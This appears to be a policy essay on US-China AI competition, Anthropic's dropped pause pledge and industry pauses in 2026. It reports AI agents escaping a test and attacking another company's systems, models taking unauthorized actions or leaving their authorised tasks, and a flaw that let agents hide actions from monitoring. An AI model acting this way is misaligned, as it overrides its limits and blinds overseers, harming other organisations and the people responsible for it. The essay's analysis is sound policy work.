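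Katzke and Futerman reply that a rational Chinese government would fear the same dangers and would race only if it expected the United States to. This is persuasive if Chinese leaders judge the dangers as Katzke and Futerman do, but they may not. American supporters of the hydrogen bomb also said that the rival would build it anyway, and they were right about Stalin. That doesn't prove the same argument is right about China today, but it shows that the argument can't be dismissed as an excuse.

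Inspections could settle some of these doubts. According to research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, arms control works best when inspectors can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and when the technology is not widely used in the rest of a country's activities. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence meets both conditions, since it would require enormous data centres and nobody depends on it yet.

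They are right about the finished product, but less clearly right about the work that leads to it. Companies are already building general-purpose systems to sell to ordinary customers, and inspectors would have to decide which new system went too far. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that inspection would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. An agreement based on counting data centres might therefore work only for a limited time.

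### How likely is a preventive attack?

Experts disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) place Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang among those who think it most likely, and Zachary Burdette and his co-authors at RAND among those who think it least likely.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that either country would attack the other to stop its AI programme. Superintelligence does not yet exist, so officials may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might fail to stop the programme. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over something that looks harmless. But they think the risk of an attack would rise sharply if one side's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. They note that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile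 crisis rather than let the balance of power change.

History gives some support to the doubters. The United States rejected preventive war against the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s it considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not. These cases are only a partial guide, because a superintelligence that could find every submarine and stop every missile might leave China defenceless, which China's first bomb could not have done to the United States.

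Fearon doubts that any AI could do this. In a 2025 collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, he argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps suggests that faster progress towards AGI could stabilise relations between the powers, while Miles Brundage warns that unrestrained competition risks disaster.

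If Fearon is right, China has less reason to attack, but plans to gain a lead first lose much of their purpose, because the United States could not dictate terms to China without being able to disarm it. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. The scare over NATO's 1983 exercise partly supports them, since Soviet air force units went on alert although nobody was planning an attack.

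Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which players who fell behind regularly ended up in military conflict. This is weak evidence, because players in a game do not have to live with the results of a war. A more likely danger is that the race would worsen the existing dispute over Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

### How a leader might make its promise believable

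Patell and Guest ask what the United States could do, before gaining any decisive advantage, to convince rivals that it would not use the advantage to destroy them. They say governments should consider this approach, but do not claim that it is the best way to prevent a war.

In the model, the rival loses $c$ if it attacks early and would lose a larger amount, $V_B$, if the leader later proved aggressive. If the rival is sure that its attack would work, it attacks when it thinks the chance of later destruction is greater than $c/V_B$. With illustrative values of $c = 20$ and $V_B = 100$, the threshold is 20%.

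The rival is also likely to be unsure about several things. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States will get it, and an 80% chance that the United States would use it. Multiplied together, these give a 24% chance that the rival will be destroyed, so it attacks. If American reassurance lowers the last figure from 80% to 50%, the total falls to 15% and the rival waits. Partial reassurance can therefore prevent a war even if the rival still has serious doubts.

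Reassurance would do much less to prevent sabotage. If the rival loses only 2 by launching a cyberattack, the threshold falls to 2%. Reassurance would then have to lower the 80% to below 7%.

It is harder to reassure a rival that feels sure the advantage is coming. The leader could make a public promise and accept a penalty $m$ for breaking it. An aggressive government would gain $V_D$ from dominating its rivals, so the promise holds only if

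$$m \geq V_D$$

The usual penalties for breaking a promise of restraint are a damaged reputation and retaliation by other countries. A country with a decisive advantage might not care about either, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, which is that governments change. Even a sincere president cannot speak for the next one, or for what he himself would want once he had such power.

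Spending money in advance doesn't convince a rival that the leader will show restraint. If the leader would lose 20 in a war and dominance is worth 100, a restrained government would pay up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive government would pay up to 120, because avoiding the war also lets it dominate later. It would therefore match any payment a restrained government was willing to make. Gorbachev's withdrawal of tank divisions was more convincing because it made an invasion harder. A comparable American gesture would have to reduce the country's ability to dominate others.

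Patell and Guest suggest some measures of this kind. The United States could place many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. It could build weapons that physically cannot fire first, or that stop working if they enter a rival's territory. It could also set some of its own important systems to shut down automatically if it attacked.

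All of these have weaknesses. An aggressive America might be strong enough to take the chips back by force. The rival would need proof that no secret weapons or data centres existed outside the arrangement, and either side might find a way to deceive the sensors. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits today.

Another proposal is to train AI systems to refuse to help destroy another country. But users still regularly get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent. Even a system that always refused such requests might help with ordinary research that later led to a weapon, or help build a successor that did not refuse.

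The United States could take more modest steps now. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, including a covert one, and gain more oversight of secret weapons programmes. Presidents could appoint people with a record of restraint. Patell and Guest expect each step to be weak on its own but hope that several together would make some difference. Some could also backfire, since new rules for AI weapons might lead China to think that the United States already had such weapons.

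### What Washington and Beijing say and do

The American government talks as if it were in a race. President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his administration has promised to remove regulations that get in the way. In September 2026, after Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, Trump played down the idea, saying the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

The United States has acted less consistently. It restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but it has loosened the rules several times and now allows some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government is not fully committed to a race. Another possible reason is pressure from companies that want to sell chips, which would also suggest that fear of China does not override every other concern.

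The evidence that China is racing to superintelligence is thin. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it were trying to get there first. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further, saying the story of a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the government sees regulation as helping China.

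This should lower confidence that China will race regardless of what the United States does, but it isn't conclusive. Governments can hide their intentions, and by October 2025 American news reports were describing more Chinese talk of superintelligence. American chip controls also make it hard to tell whether China is choosing not to race or lacks the chips to do so. The refugee scientists of 1939 faced a similar uncertainty about Germany.

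There is less evidence about what Chinese leaders fear. Patell and Guest cite a study of Chinese military researchers who treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power, although a private company had built it. If Chinese officials think the same way about today's systems, they may see every advance by an American company as a step in a government plan. They could also see a proposal for both countries to slow down as containment, because it would preserve a lead that American chip controls help maintain.

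Washington has adopted only part of the lead-first plans. It wants to win, as Aschenbrenner and Amodei advised, but it has not clearly committed to use its lead to work on safety or to offer China a settlement afterwards. The plan has not led to an attack, but its later stages, which were supposed to justify the risks of the first, have little official support. If Washington continues this way, China will have to judge the American lead without even a promise that the United States will show restraint later.

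The two governments have begun to talk about AI. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement the next day used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November.

An incident channel could help when a system fails by accident and its owner suspects an attack, though it does not limit what either side builds, and a government that had committed sabotage could use it to lie. Rendall and colleagues also recommend sharing research on AI safety, since neither country gains if the other loses control of its AI. They point out that during the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research requires less trust than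 a pause, because a country that shares a safety method loses little if its rival keeps racing.

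## AI companies: safety pledges and pauses among competitors, 2023–2026

AI companies compete with one another as well as across borders. None expects a commercial rival to destroy it, but a company that falls behind may lose customers, staff and influence over how the technology develops. Anthropic has also argued that if it doesn't keep up, less careful companies will build the most powerful systems. In February 2026 it used this argument to justify replacing a promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Between August and December, however, both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped or delayed some of their own training without any binding agreement that competitors would do the same.

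### The argument from a careless rival

In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams cut precautions because of enmity. Tan's model adds another motive, which is trusting one's own precautions more than a rival's. It can keep a company from pausing even if the company doesn't care who wins. Let $w$ be the company's chance of finishing first, $a$ the risk of disaster if it does, and $b$ the risk if its rival does. The total risk is

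$$wa + (1-w)b$$

Suppose a pause would cut the company's risk from 10% to 5%, while its rival's stays at 20%. The effect of pausing then depends on how far ahead the company is.

| | Chance of finishing first | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Close race, company continues | 50% | 15% |
| Close race, company pauses | 10% | 18.5% |
| Company far ahead and continues | 90% | 11% |
| Company far ahead and pauses | 80% | 8% |

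In a close race, pausing raises the total risk because it lets the more dangerous developer take the lead. A company that is far ahead can pause and probably still finish first.

The argument holds only if the rival's risk is much higher. If the rival's risk were also 10%, pausing in the close race would lower the total slightly, from 10% to 9.5%. A pause might also take pressure off the rival. If that lowered the rival's risk from 20% to 15%, the total after pausing would be 14%, slightly lower than if the company continued. And if two companies each think the other is the careless one, at most one of them is right, but neither will pause.

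A company's fear of a careless competitor is easier to relieve than a government's fear of being destroyed by a rival. The company only has to know what precautions its competitor takes, which outside inspectors can check, whereas the government has to judge what its rival intends.

### The pledge of 2023 and its replacement

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. It matched levels of AI capability with the safeguards each would require. The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

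In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in anticipation of this situation, which it conceded "has not yet arisen".

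The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from a more demanding list of measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. An appendix describes how competitors' position would affect the company's conduct.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
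| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a better safeguard, which it could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" means, roughly, able to double the speed of AI progress. Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race against a careless competitor. By the arithmetic above, pausing does the most harm in such a race, so the policy is consistent. But a company also has the most reason to cut corners then, and Anthropic itself decides whether it still has a lead.

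Anthropic kept its protections against the use of its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It also promised to publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. Its board and a separate oversight trust must both approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that competitors are dangerous anyway.

### Reasons, criticism and defence

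Anthropic gave reasons besides competition in its announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It wrote that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It added that the strictest requirements might be impossible to meet without collective action, citing a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic had kept its pledge in May 2025 by introducing the policy's third level of safeguards, which it could do at reasonable cost.

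Semafor reported the change as the end of Anthropic's pledge to pause. One executive had told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The objection is that people bind themselves in advance because they expect to be tempted later. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would put the company at a serious disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before that point.

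Anthropic's best defence is that its old rules could have forced it to stop indefinitely, because some of the required safeguards might have been impossible for any single company to achieve. It says it could have avoided this by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that compliance was easy, which would have made the promise meaningless. That is a fair reason to change the rules openly, but it does not show that the new rules had to omit any promise to pause when rivals are close. Anthropic could, for instance, have promised a pause of fixed length in that situation.

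OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and both frameworks came to include clauses about competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment, and its safeguards would still have to be more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. If every company has such a clause, one careless developer can lead the others to relax their safeguards.

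By early 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind were suggesting that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. In June, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause AI development. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not "private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, issued on 8 July, still included the competitor appendix.

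### What stopped, and for how long

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company's systems. Anthropic then disclosed less severe incidents of its own. Over the next five months the two companies held back in several ways.

| Company and date | What stopped | How long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Some training of its latest models, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first; the large run waited until 28 August | Training resumed and the large run went ahead |
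| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Higher-risk training environments and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks for the training environments | Reassigned teams could return to their old work after meeting security criteria |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training of its most capable models, and most internal use of them | 11 days | Training and internal use resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | The October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelved the release | OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by late November |
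| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Still delayed in early December |

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback on the results. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources to safety. The dates for its September pause come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks in internal tests. The blogger thezvi mentions the release of the two later models in *AI #196*.

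Anthropic's summer measures went beyond training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Fortune (2026) reports that these transfers began in April, before OpenAI's July incident.

Employees' calls for a slower pace had meanwhile led to a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Axios said the companies had joined forces to sign. The letter did not stop any training, and on 1 September Axios wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping".

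On 12 September Dario Amodei called for a slower pace across the industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a more capable group of agents behaving as OpenAI's had in July could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
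2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law got in the way.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

The four biggest AI labs all endorsed slower development within a nine-hour span, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, promised to match the evaluator commitment, in a post quoted in Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold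 new abilities from the public.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed on 15 September, implying that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it does not require anyone to stop training.

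### Why they held back

Incidents best explain OpenAI's pauses. Both followed an escape by one of its models, and the September pause ended once the company had repaired the weaknesses it found. In the formula above, the incidents raised OpenAI's estimate of $a$, the risk from its own system, and the repairs lowered it again. The practical burden of continuing had also grown. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

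Incidents explain Anthropic's winter delay less well. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, had caused it. Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection for the new model's weights before starting pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. The company may still have learned from OpenAI's trouble, since Amodei had argued that every company should act as if the July attack had happened to it.

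A company can delay more easily when it has a lead. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, but only 12% of a one-year lead over a Chinese one. If Anthropic's lead over American competitors was as small as this suggests, the delay seems to go further than its policy required.

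An earlier and longer case appears in *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches. It cites Amodei's claim that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in the same months, so it was more willing to hold back a model than to promise that it would.

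Rival companies matched each other's statements much more than their pauses. OpenAI had already paused in August, before the joint endorsements. During its second pause, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when nobody may overtake, but noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. The best evidence of imitation is Altman's promise on evaluators, which he made the same day as Amodei's.

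Political pressure was growing too. By August the White House was planning to vet advanced models before release. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write that in November California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, and an updated bill in Congress named self-improving AI as a catastrophic risk. Companies that expect regulation may slow down to avoid stricter rules, or to help write them. But in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) cautioned in September that other forces were still pushing for speed.

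These events weaken the claim that no company can slow down alone. OpenAI stopped for 11 days and Anthropic for longer, and both continued to release leading models. The claim could still hold for a year-long pause, which would outlast any of the leads Amodei described.

### Checking the claims

The newsletter Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to begin. The newsletter also supplies the best evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October ahead of its public share sale in November, stated that the company had put off training a new base model "for more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The prospectus also shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay at least five weeks before Amodei announced it.

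Anthropic's CEO announced the training delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, eleven days after the company's shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% that morning, but a stock index added the company the same day, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) led with the delay.

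UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued at Anthropic during the pause and would make up for part of the lost time. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following. A company gives up more by moving researchers than by publishing an essay, because they cannot do their old work at the same time. In Kydd's terms, this makes the move a stronger signal, since a company that only wanted to look careful would be less willing to do it.

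The strongest outside evidence is a less flattering analysis of Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff, published on 5 November by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If the pace has doubled, a company that stops for six weeks still makes about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it did before. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. METR's review began before Amodei's September essay, and Anthropic redacted much of the report, so it is better evidence of the speed he wanted to reduce than of whether he reduced it.

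Embedded evaluators could settle some of these doubts, because they could see training schedules and which projects continued. Anthropic has begun working with them. thezvi welcomes this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but judges that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. In an earlier pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its main safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

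OpenAI has published figures on how well its successive models predict text and suggested that companies use this measure as another way to track the pace of progress. Such figures could show a slowdown that would not show up in a record of pause dates, if someone independent confirmed them.

### Leading in order to be careful

Anthropic's strategy has always been to build leading models, then show that careful development can succeed commercially, and so draw competitors into what Amodei calls a race to the top. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. OpenAI's adoption of the evaluator commitment is some evidence that the strategy works, but METR's finding shows its downside.

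The fear behind the strategy of staying ahead was partly correct, because competitors were close and the July attack showed that a careless one could do harm. But Anthropic had incidents of its own, and OpenAI also stopped training when it found a problem, so the two companies differed less in care than advocates of staying ahead assume.

Amodei now wants the law to require the restraint that Anthropic said it could not promise alone. He proposes that Congress require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI improving itself, and a slower pace. As a trial, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research how to make later models more capable. It wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. Within the United States, such a law would remove the argument that waiting lets a careless rival get ahead, because the rival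 would have to wait too.

It would not bind developers abroad, and on that point Amodei's reasoning is closer to the older fear of rival states. He rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead allows. He would pause research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then negotiate, and resume slowly only if China seemed determined to race regardless.

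Amodei's own estimates give Lifland some support. In September he wrote that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. In November he wrote that the lead over Chinese models was rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Unless export controls on chips lengthen that lead, or China slows down too, Anthropic would lose it before getting the extra time he thinks it needs.
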